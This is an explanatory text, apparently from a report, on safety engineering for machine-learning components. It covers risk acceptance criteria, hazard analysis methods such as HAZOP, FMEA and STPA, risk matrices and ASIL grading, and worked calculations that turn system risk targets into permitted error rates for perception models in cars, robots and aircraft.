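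In practice the limit is harder to meet than it appears from the curve, because the developer must also show from a finite test that it has been met. If the developer wants the chance of wrongly confirming the target to be below 1 in 10,000, either the true error rate must be well below the limit or the test must be very large.

HSE's framework already combines a ceiling with ALARP. The proposal adds a ceiling strict enough to make a difference, and a separate argument for each criterion. The ALARP argument is weaker for AI, because engineers have little evidence about how much each development method reduces errors. Engineers who combine criteria must also first assign each identified risk to the criteria that apply to it, because one criterion may be based on deaths per year, another on severe accidents per year, and a third only on a positive balance (*Risk Management Core*, 2023).

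### Problems with averages and human baselines

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose that, over the same number of hours, human drivers in a city kill 7 car occupants and 3 pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 2 occupants and 5 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 10 to 7, but pedestrian deaths rise by two-thirds. Path-planning software can cause such a shift. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that a car that plans its path to minimise its own risk may increase the risk to others. Overall traffic risk was lowest when the planner balanced the risks to all road users, which slightly increased the risk to the car itself.

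The remedy is to apply the criterion to each group as well as to the total. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* distinguishes society, the users of automated vehicles and several subgroups of other road users. These other road users may also warrant a stricter limit. In research that Junietz and colleagues review, people accept a yearly risk of death of about 10⁻⁵ from their jobs, 10⁻⁶ from risks they do not choose, such as a train crash, and 10⁻⁷ from major technologies such as chemical plants. A pedestrian neither chooses the automated car nor gains much from it. The drawback of assessing each group separately is that each has fewer accidents, so both the baseline and the system's own rate become less certain.

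Human baselines also depend on which drivers and vehicles they include. Suppose that in BMW's illustration, drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 5% of the hours but 60 of the 150 severe injuries and deaths. The rate for all other drivers is then 90/(0.95 × 10⁹), or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than a third below the average. As for vehicles, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a positive risk balance against a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, which presumably has modern driver assistance and crashes less often than the average car.

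No statistical method can determine which drivers are the right comparison, but a manufacturer can at least publish its choice and use the safety factor to make the result less sensitive to it. With k = 2, the limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ is also below the rate for the careful drivers. The baseline will also need updating, because conventional cars are becoming safer.

Excluding a dangerous situation from the operational design domain is usually the most effective way to reduce risk, as Werling and colleagues note, but it can also tighten the criterion. If rain accounts for 10% of driving hours and 50 of the 150 severe injuries and deaths, human drivers in dry weather cause 100/(0.9 × 10⁹), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, per hour. A system that switches off in rain has to beat this lower rate. The stricter baseline is fair, though a developer may feel punished for caution. Because the system leaves the harder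 hours to people, comparing it with all-weather driving would credit it with safety that comes from the weather.

Some AI functions have no predecessor. No earlier machine judged whether a person was giving way to it, so the robot cannot be compared with one, as GAMAB requires. Often a human did the job instead, so the reference can be a human, such as a forklift driver. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising basis for many systems that use machine learning. Where no human did the job either, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests using existing safety standards or the views of experts and users who know the setting. MEM can also be used, since it needs no comparable system.

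Nobody can prove a positive risk balance statistically before release. Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus data on four generations of airliners. Each new generation at first had more fatal accidents per flight than the aircraft already in service, but after five to ten years it had the fewest. They argue that automated cars may follow the same course, and that a stricter approval process could cost lives by delaying a technology that improves with use. This history supports close monitoring after release. It gives weaker support for accepting a worse start, because early passengers bore a risk that benefited later ones. Accepting a worse start is also hard to reconcile with the ethics commission's condition, unless "promises" refers to the long run.

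### What regulators of automated driving require

Regulators have mostly chosen a human driver as the baseline, but they don't all define that baseline the same way. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules of the United Nations, the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 cars, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles that need no driver within their operational design domain, both call a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Only the EU regulation ties this criterion to the operational design domain. It also gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is ten times the human death rate in BMW's illustration for motorway traffic jams.

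The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It explicitly uses the term "acceptably safe standard". Nolte and colleagues judge it the most consistent of the texts they examined, although in early 2025 they knew of no detailed rules to implement it.

The German ordinance on autonomous vehicles contains three different safety criteria. One passage requires that operation not endanger life and limb, which no vehicle can achieve. Another allows the general risk typical of local traffic. A third requires test cases that can show the vehicles are safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues conclude that these contradictions leave manufacturers in legal uncertainty that perhaps only courts can resolve.

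Whether a car is approved can depend on whether it is compared with an average driver or a careful one. In BMW's illustration, the average driver causes 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries and deaths per hour, while drivers who are sober, attentive and within the speed limit cause 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. A system that causes 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful ones, so it could meet the German standard of typical local risk and fail the British standard of a careful driver.

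## Finding and ranking hazards by expert judgement

A risk acceptance criterion covers the harm from all of a system's hazards, but engineers can only count the hazards they have thought of. They look for hazards by going through the design with people who know it, using a method that stops the group from skipping the parts everyone considers safe.

### HAZOP step by step

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry about 50 years ago. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe four steps:

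1. Define the scope and assemble a team of specialists in the system's design, operation and maintenance.
2. Divide the system into nodes, each with a function, and draw the flows between them.
3. Combine guide words with the attributes of each node or flow to produce deviations from the intended design.
4. For each deviation that could be dangerous, record the causes, the consequences and the safeguards.

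Guide words are short prompts such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "early" and "late". The team combines them with attributes of the system, such as the flow of coolant through a pipe or of images from a camera. When it combines "no" with "flow", the team has to ask what happens if the coolant stops, even if every member is sure that it never will.

Dong and colleagues carried out a HAZOP on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables and then docks itself in a cage. A neural network recognises objects in its camera images. The team began by writing down what the mission must achieve: recognise every asset due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely. They then examined the data flows, including the one from the object detector to the path planner. Qi and colleagues, who worked on the same vehicle project, published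 further rows:

| Data flow | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector to path planner | Wrong value | Misclassification | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance, collision, failed inspection | Acoustic guidance; minimum classifier reliability for critical objects; maximum safe distance when uncertain |
| Camera to classifier | No action | Brief loss of sensor data | Erratic path | Acoustic guidance; route planned in advance; maximum safe distance when uncertain |
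| Camera to classifier | No action | Permanent loss of sensor data | Insufficient power | Camera monitor that checks for blank images |

The camera monitor would not detect a misclassification, and one of the safeguards listed for that case is unfinished. Qi and colleagues require the classifier's reliability for critical objects to be above "X", but the team cannot work out a value for X from a HAZOP.

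Safeguards can create new safety requirements. If the vehicle relies on acoustic guidance when the camera fails, the guidance has to work at that moment. Dong and colleagues therefore repeat the HAZOP after adding safeguards.

### From table rows to event chains

Engineers cannot draw a fault tree straight from such a table, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues first write out the events that connect one cause to one consequence. Their example leads from a misclassified asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. Such a chain might run as follows:

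1. The detector mistakes a pipeline for a harmless object.
2. The planner does not apply the minimum distance for pipelines.
3. It plans a path that passes too close.
4. The controller steers the vehicle along that path.
5. The vehicle is too close to the pipeline.

Each chain becomes one path in a fault tree, with the cause at the bottom as a basic event and the consequence at the top. Chains with the same consequence join on the way up, and the engineers decide how the events combine where they join. If a separate sonar would also keep the vehicle away from the pipeline, the vehicle gets too close only when the detector and the sonar both fail, so the engineers use an AND gate. If either failure is enough, they use an OR gate. They can then assign probabilities to the events in the tree.

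### Hazards that begin in the training data

In an ordinary HAZOP, the search for causes ends at "misclassification". Qi and colleagues extend it into the model's development, with nodes for data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings and deployment. They add guide words such as "incapable", for data that cannot be labelled, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. Applying "wrong" to "label", for example, identifies labelling errors that lead to low prediction accuracy, and the safeguard is to check the labels. They call this a latent hazard because a wrong label can cause injury only when the vehicle acts on what the model learned from it.

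A further level, which treats groups of layers inside the network as nodes, is less convincing. An entry such as "too few layers" names a possible cause of wrong outputs, but the team cannot tell from the table whether it caused any. Links between the levels also depend on experts choosing the same guide word for related problems, and Qi and colleagues admit that this choice is subjective. They allow a team to stop before the innermost level if measures at the higher levels deal with every hazard.

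### Broken parts and unsafe commands

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects up through the system. A camera may deliver a blank, frozen or blurred image, and each has a different effect on the robot. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists FMEA among the basic tools of safety-critical design. Engineers can enter "misses a person" as a failure mode of a neural network, but this does not help them find the conditions in which the network misses people.

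Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI systems when used alone, because engineers developed them for parts that fail at random and at measurable rates. Both methods can miss failures caused by interactions between parts, and neither uncovers design errors. This is a sound objection to relying on FMEA alone to find hazards. It is weaker against fault trees for a model with a known operational profile, because the model's errors then have a measurable frequency.

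System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe control actions. Engineers draw the controllers, sensors, actuators and human operators as a set of control loops and ask when each command would be dangerous. For the warehouse robot's brake command, they would consider four cases:

- The controller gives no command although a person is in the path.
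- It brakes hard while the robot carries a tall load, which topples.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brake while the person is still there.

None of these requires a broken part. The second may not depart from the design at all, since the specification may call for hard braking. A HAZOP can miss such a case because it is based on the assumption that hazards come only from deviations. Qi and colleagues nevertheless find HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA.

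The methods can support each other. In slides for HSE, Chambers (2025) proposes adapting HAZOP, fault trees, layer of protection analysis (which examines how far successive safeguards reduce a risk) and a form of FMEA that also ranks failures. The aim is a procedure that traditional engineers and AI specialists can follow together. The proposal does not change HSE's guidance.

No method can prove that a team's list of hazards is complete. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) see a similar gap in EU law, because neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why a machine that meets all the requirements would be safe. They recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, but found no detailed published example for AI in machinery. They want to develop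 one in public so that outsiders can challenge its reasoning. This could reveal overlooked hazards, but it would not prove that none remain.

Wolny and colleagues also interpret "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation narrowly, as covering only models that keep learning in use. But they point out that a frozen person detector may still need assessment by a notified body, because devices that detect people appear on a second list in the Regulation. Outside assessment of these devices can be compulsory if no harmonised standard (one written to support the law) exists for the product.

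### Three ways to rank a hazard

A team that has found many hazards must decide which need the most work. A **risk matrix** has severity categories along one side and frequency categories along the other. Khlaaf uses a version from a US military standard, with severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A rating of 2B, for "critical" and "probable", applies to a skin cancer classifier that may overlook tumours on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples.

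A **risk graph** replaces the grid with a sequence of questions. In the machinery standard ISO 13849, the questions are how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. The answers determine a performance level from a to e. The warehouse robot can cause serious injury, and people cross its path several times an hour. If they can usually step aside, the level is d, which allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the aisles are too narrow to step aside, the level is e, and the permitted rate is ten times lower.

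The car industry combines severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) into an **automotive safety integrity level** (ASIL). The ISO 26262 classes, leaving out the zero classes for negligible cases, are:

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Less than once a year for most drivers | Simple |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Normally possible |
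| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Difficult or impossible |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives "QM" (quality management), for which ISO 26262 imposes no special safety requirements.

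Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, rate a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they keep watching the road. The hazard is that it switches on when the car is on a similar road close to a motorway. The car could then collide with a vehicle beside it:

- **Severity is S2**, because the injuries could be severe but people would probably survive.
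- **Exposure is E2**, because most drivers are in this situation a few times a year.
- **Controllability is C2**, because a driver who is watching the road can normally take over.

The total is 6, so the hazard is QM. With exposure at E3 it would be ASIL A, and with controllability at C3 as well it would be ASIL B.

### Ties, reversed rankings and disagreement

Sorting continuous quantities into a few categories loses information. Suppose a warehouse has frequency bands of 0.01 to 0.1 ("occasional") and 0.1 to 1 ("probable") accidents a year, and calls any accident that costs between 10 and 100 working days "major":

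| Hazard | Accidents a year | Days lost per accident | Days lost a year | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling load | 0.09 | 90 | 8.1 | Occasional, major |
| Pinched hand | 0.011 | 11 | 0.12 | Occasional, major |
| Tripping over a parked robot | 0.11 | 11 | 1.2 | Probable, major |

The falling load and the pinched hand rank equally, although the falling load leads to 67 times as many lost working days. Tripping ranks above the falling load, although it leads to only about a seventh as many.

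Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the errors of risk matrices mathematically. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the severe accidents are the rare ones, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Many safety functions have hazards of this kind.

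Multiplying category numbers does not help, because the ranking can depend on whether the worst category is numbered 1 or 5. A review published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) examined 30 papers that recommended risk matrices and found no agreed way of scoring. In some schemes a higher number means a higher risk, and in others it means a lower risk. Suppose hazard A has the lowest of five likelihoods and the highest of five severities, and hazard B has the second-lowest likelihood and the middle severity. If the worst category is 5, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, so B ranks as worse. If the worst category is 1, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 4 × 3 = 12, so A ranks as worse because its score is lower.

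*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that they remain popular because they are simple and need little data. A team can use them for a first sorting of hazards, provided it does not discard any solely because they rank low. Matrices are too coarse to determine how often a model may be wrong.

Raters also disagree. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) explains that ISO 26262 gives sample tables for the three ratings but no method for choosing between classes. Experts rely on their own experience instead, so two teams may rate the same hazard differently, and one team may change its rating from one month to the next. Companies also have a financial incentive to assign low ASIL grades. At ASIL C and D, for example, the standard highly recommends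 a test that compares the software with the design model, which adds considerable cost.

Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for severity and controllability and had international safety experts apply them in a workshop. The ratings varied less, but the experts still interpreted incomplete rules in their own ways. Agreement is also not enough, because experts who follow the same mistaken rule will all give the same wrong rating.

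### When a low grade hides a perception error

An AI component with a QM rating may still need further safety analysis, though the rating can lead developers to believe otherwise. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, show this with their hands-off system, in which a perception module decides whether the car is on a motorway. If the module wrongly decides that it is, the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car may then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something, even though no part has broken.

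Their fault analysis rated this hazard QM on the grounds that the driver is responsible for switching the system on only where it is safe. But the driver may not know exactly which roads are safe for it, and the car has just offered the function. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, requires a closer look at the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here (S2 and C2).

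That test leaves out exposure for good reason. A hardware fault occurs at a random moment, so it is unlikely to coincide with a situation that arises only a few times a year. But the situation itself may cause a perception error, if the side road looks like a motorway, and its rarity then gives much less protection. A situation that each driver meets a few times a year also occurs several million times a year in a fleet of a million cars.

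Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, without measuring how often the module makes this mistake, and derive requirements from that assumption. So the case shows that a QM grade cannot rule out an unacceptable risk, but it does not show whether this system's risk is unacceptable.

The paper's requirements include combining satellite positioning, camera and radar, and making no more than one false classification in ten hours, or 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The paper also mentions a target of at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At the maximum rate of false classifications, meeting this target would require that no more than one in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. The paper offers no evidence for that proportion.

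### Operators and organisations

Many AI systems advise a person who then has to act, and the rating of a component says little about how well the two work together. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the usual definition of risk as a set of scenarios s, each with a likelihood f and consequences c. They add a factor for "socio-technical alignment" (STA):

R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

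The factor ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value means people, technology and organisation work well together, and a higher value means they make the risk worse. The factor depends on how clearly the operators can see what the AI does and where its limits are, how competent they are and how far they trust the AI, and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are.

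Flehmig and colleagues tried the idea on a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. A model predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, and a warning gives operators time to intervene before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compared a basic design with one that also monitors the model and checks its inputs. In the traditional calculation, the additions reduce risk because the model misses fewer leaks. But if nobody explains the monitor properly, operators may face conflicting alarms and respond worse than before.

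Flehmig and colleagues compared the two designs only qualitatively, without calculating STA for either, and they say the case is not a formal validation. They also leave open how to combine the three parts, and their "×" stands for interaction, not necessarily multiplication. If it meant multiplication, the worst organisation could at most double the risk while a good one could reduce it almost to zero, which is hard to justify.

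Double counting is also a danger. If an analyst has already estimated how often these particular operators will respond to a warning, f includes much of the effect of their training and trust. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can contain such influences but worry that analysts overlook them. A simpler remedy would be to re-estimate the operators' response whenever the design changes.

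### General-purpose models without operating limits

A HAZOP team knows which situations to consider for a warehouse robot because the robot has an operational design domain. A general-purpose model that answers questions on any subject has no such domain. Khlaaf argues that this makes it impossible to assess the model's risk as a whole, because it has too many applications, each with its own hazards. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

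Developers of ordinary software gain confidence through techniques such as formal verification, which proves that a program has a stated property. Khlaaf argues that these techniques do not transfer well to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also objects to equating alignment, the effort to make AI pursue human goals and values, with safety. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still injure someone, as the robot with the toppling load does.

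The proposed solution is to assess risk separately for each intended use. Assessors choose an application, such as health care, and go through five categories: the application itself, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. They record the hazards that arise from combining these, rate them in the matrix, add safeguards and then rate the hazards again. For the skin cancer classifier, combining health care, training data and race leads assessors directly to the missed tumours.

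This gives a team a more systematic way to search for hazards than a general list of AI harms, but it does not limit the inputs the model will receive. A car's operational design domain can exclude fog, and the car can disable self-driving in fog. Labelling a language model's application "law" does not stop users from asking the model about medicine. Developers would still have to restrict the inputs before anyone could describe an operational profile. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, so the frequency part of every rating still depends on the assessors' judgement.

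## Turning a system target into an error rate for the model

A risk acceptance criterion limits injuries per hour, but a developer measures the share of images that a model gets wrong. The car standards are vague about how to convert one into the other, and aviation guidance has a similar gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) offers only limited help in translating assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its learned part.

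### From situation to injury

A model's error injures someone only if several other things also happen. For short-lived situations, such as another car cutting in, Werling and colleagues multiply them:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

In one of their invented examples, an automated car follows another in a traffic jam. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. If the automated car doesn't react, it will certainly hit this vehicle, and one such collision in ten is fatal. The situation arises once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. If the manufacturer allows 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this situation, the permitted probability of wrong behaviour is

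10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters. The car cannot avoid a vehicle it has not detected, so its perception system has to be at least this reliable.

Other situations last for some time, and a failure at any moment creates the hazard. Following a lorry is an example. The equation then uses a share of time and an hourly failure rate:

injury rate = share of driving time in the situation × rate of wrong behaviour per hour × probability of collision × probability of injury

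Suppose a car spends 10% of its time behind lorries, half of its wrong reactions there lead to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. To meet a target of at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car can make at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ wrong reactions per hour spent behind lorries.

The later factors can relax the requirement. The warehouse robot's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per encounter assumed that every miss injures someone. If people step aside nine times out of ten, and one contact in four causes a serious injury, the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 40 times looser. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) also derives a learned component's permitted error probability from an hourly failure limit and a demand rate, based on the technical specification IEC TS 62998-1.

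Some hazards are rare enough to need no requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between an automated car and the vehicle ahead 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes severe injury, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which they accept. In another example, the failure rate the equation permits for automatic lane changes seems unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so they advise against offering the function.

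The budgets for all situations, plus a share for hazards that nobody has identified, must add up to no more than the overall limit. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, suggest a way to estimate that share. A US catalogue of pre-crash situations covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so a developer who has analysed every situation in it could use the remaining 0.6% as a starting point. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for errors that only a neural network would make.

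Multiplying averages can also understate the risk. Suppose lorries make up 10% of encounters and other cars make up the rest. The system misses 1 in 100,000 lorries, and half of the resulting collisions are fatal. It misses 1 in 1,000,000 cars, and 1 in 20 of those collisions is fatal. Multiplying the average miss probability by the average probability of death gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per encounter. Calculating the risk for each group and adding the results gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, about three times as much, because the vehicles that the system misses most often are also the most dangerous to hit. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting such situations or using cautious estimates.

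### Dividing the target among components

The permitted probability of wrong behaviour applies to the whole chain of sensor, model, controller and brake. Engineers use a fault tree to divide it among these parts. Failure probabilities roughly add at an OR gate when they are small, and multiply at an AND gate when the failures are independent.

Suppose a robot's stopping function is allowed to fail in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, and the camera hardware and the brake each account for 10⁻⁴. Under the OR gate, that leaves 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the model. If a laser scanner also detects people but misses one in 100, an AND gate combines the model and the scanner. The model may then miss 3 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.01 = 0.03 of people, 100 times as many as without the scanner.

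The second figure is valid only if the scanner's misses are unrelated to the model's, but dust in the air could affect both. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, adds that protective layers must also be independent of the event that triggers them. A storm that makes a car skid may also block its camera's view. Where such links matter, Jahanian recommends a fault tree that includes them instead of simple multiplication.

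A basic fault tree also assumes each event either happens or doesn't. A car that detects an obstacle half a second late may still brake enough to turn a fatal collision into a minor one. Counting the late detection as a complete failure overstates the risk, so Werling and colleagues use fault trees for early estimates and more detailed models later.

### Detecting No Entry signs from an aircraft

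Pai does the whole calculation for the system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. A failure of this system counts as minor because the pilots also look for the signs themselves, so the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour applies.

A fault tree divides this limit among the cockpit warning system, the controller, the hardware and the learned component. Pai keeps the budget from an earlier assessment, which gave the learned component 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of what the limit permits over an average four-hour flight. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states the target per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs in effect makes it a limit per sign.

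At its top taxi speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft has about 1.2 seconds to detect a sign. It must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s², which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The system uses 12 images from the 1.2 seconds. A neural network examines each image separately, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order.

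The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai specifies a slightly stricter limit of 0.1, at which the probability of missing a sign is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. On this calculation, a network that fails on one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

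Pai also limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows at most two misses. This limit is less useful as a pass mark because, by the same formula, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it in about 11% of sets.

The developer must then show that the network's miss rate really is low enough. A test gives only an estimate, and Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound its error. To keep the probability of an error greater than ε below δ, the number n of independent test images must satisfy

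n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. These values require 26,393 images. If the network misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which leaves some margin below 12.4%. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution of inputs, so it usually requires more data than necessary. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer images. For a miss rate near 0.1, it requires about 6,800. Both methods require independent images, so 12 images of the same sign taken during one approach to it do not count as 12 independent images.

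### When misses come in runs

The same problem affects the binomial formula. The 12 images show one sign in the same light from almost the same direction, about a tenth of a second apart. If the network misses the sign in the first image because of dirt on it, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses a sign either in all 12 images or in none. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

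A much smaller problem would still put the system over its target. Suppose the network can never recognise 1% of signs, and misses the others in about 9% of images. Its overall miss rate is still 0.1, so it meets the requirement for single images. But the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target. To meet the target, no more than one sign in 5,000 could be unrecognisable, even if the network recognised every other sign.

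Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but gives two arguments for assuming that they are. First, random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and the requirements meet the target "by construction". Second, the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Developers must check the finished system with realistic, correlated image sequences, and may not use the binomial formula for that check.

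The first argument is weak. The requirements guarantee that the target is met only if errors are independent, and a safety assessment has to rule out the worse half of the range between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. The second argument is sound. Tests with real sequences could reveal that the system misses one sign in 100, but they would have to cover thousands of separate approaches to signs. A limit for single images was appealing because it seemed to avoid this. A limit of 0.1 per image is best treated as a design goal, and the limit per sign as the safety requirement.

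Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, distinguishes two kinds of error. Some errors are isolated, so changing a single pixel may correct the output, and the next image is no more likely than usual to cause an error. Others occur where training data was scarce or the task is harder, and the next image is then likely to cause an error too. Because a good average can hide these weak regions, the report recommends measuring errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions and reducing the second kind as far as possible.

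Salay and colleagues build this separation into the calculation. In their case study, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car and detects it with a laser scanner (lidar) and a neural network ten times a second. A tracking program remembers the stopped car until the network has missed it nine times in a row. Simulation showed that five further misses could interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. At least 14 misses among the 55 scans of the longest approach are therefore necessary for a crash, and Salay and colleagues calculate their probability separately for ordinary and crowded scenes:

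| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Almost 90% of this comes from crowded scenes, although the network's measured miss rate was slightly lower there. The bound for crowded scenes is high because the sample contains only 67 scans, so testing more of these scenes would be an easier first step than changing the network.

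The bound is far too high for a real car. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h a car passes 80 junctions an hour, so there could be up to one crash in about 125 hours. They chose cautious values throughout, such as counting every approach with 14 misses as a crash, so the true rate under their assumptions should be lower.

This calculation still treats misses within each type of scene as independent. Salay and colleagues consider that appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the network may miss in every scan. They propose separate formulas for the two groups. For the airport signs, that would give

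P(sign missed) = (1 − u) × 5 × 10⁻⁵ + u × 1

where u is the share of signs that the network never recognises. If u is one in 10,000, the result is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which meets the target. If u is one in 1,000, the result is about 10⁻³, five times the target. The developer therefore has to estimate u, which requires tests with many different signs. Extra images of the same signs do not help.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) uses a similar idea while the car is driving. Its tracking program estimates the probability that each object is detectable and updates it with every scan. A black car that absorbs the laser light may be undetectable for several scans, so a miss is more likely for that car than for one that has been detected steadily. The method improves tracking but does not by itself provide a limit on the risk.

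The length of detection gaps can matter more than the number of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle while the car's perception failed at varying rates. Collisions became less frequent as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. Even at a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short. A requirement for such a system should therefore limit the longest gap as well as the average miss rate.

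### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a warehouse robot's camera records 10,000 images, and 100 of them show a person in the robot's path. A model that never detects anyone is correct on the other 9,900 images, so its accuracy is 99%. But the risk calculation requires the miss rate among the 100 images that show a person, which is 100%.

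Only some misses are dangerous. A car's detector may miss a parked van on the far side of a junction without affecting the car's path. Salay and colleagues therefore propose "risk-aware" measures, which count only errors that could contribute to a particular hazard. Their case study counts only failures to detect the vehicle directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same scenario to a camera and counts a missed car as hazardous only if the car is within a defined region of the image.

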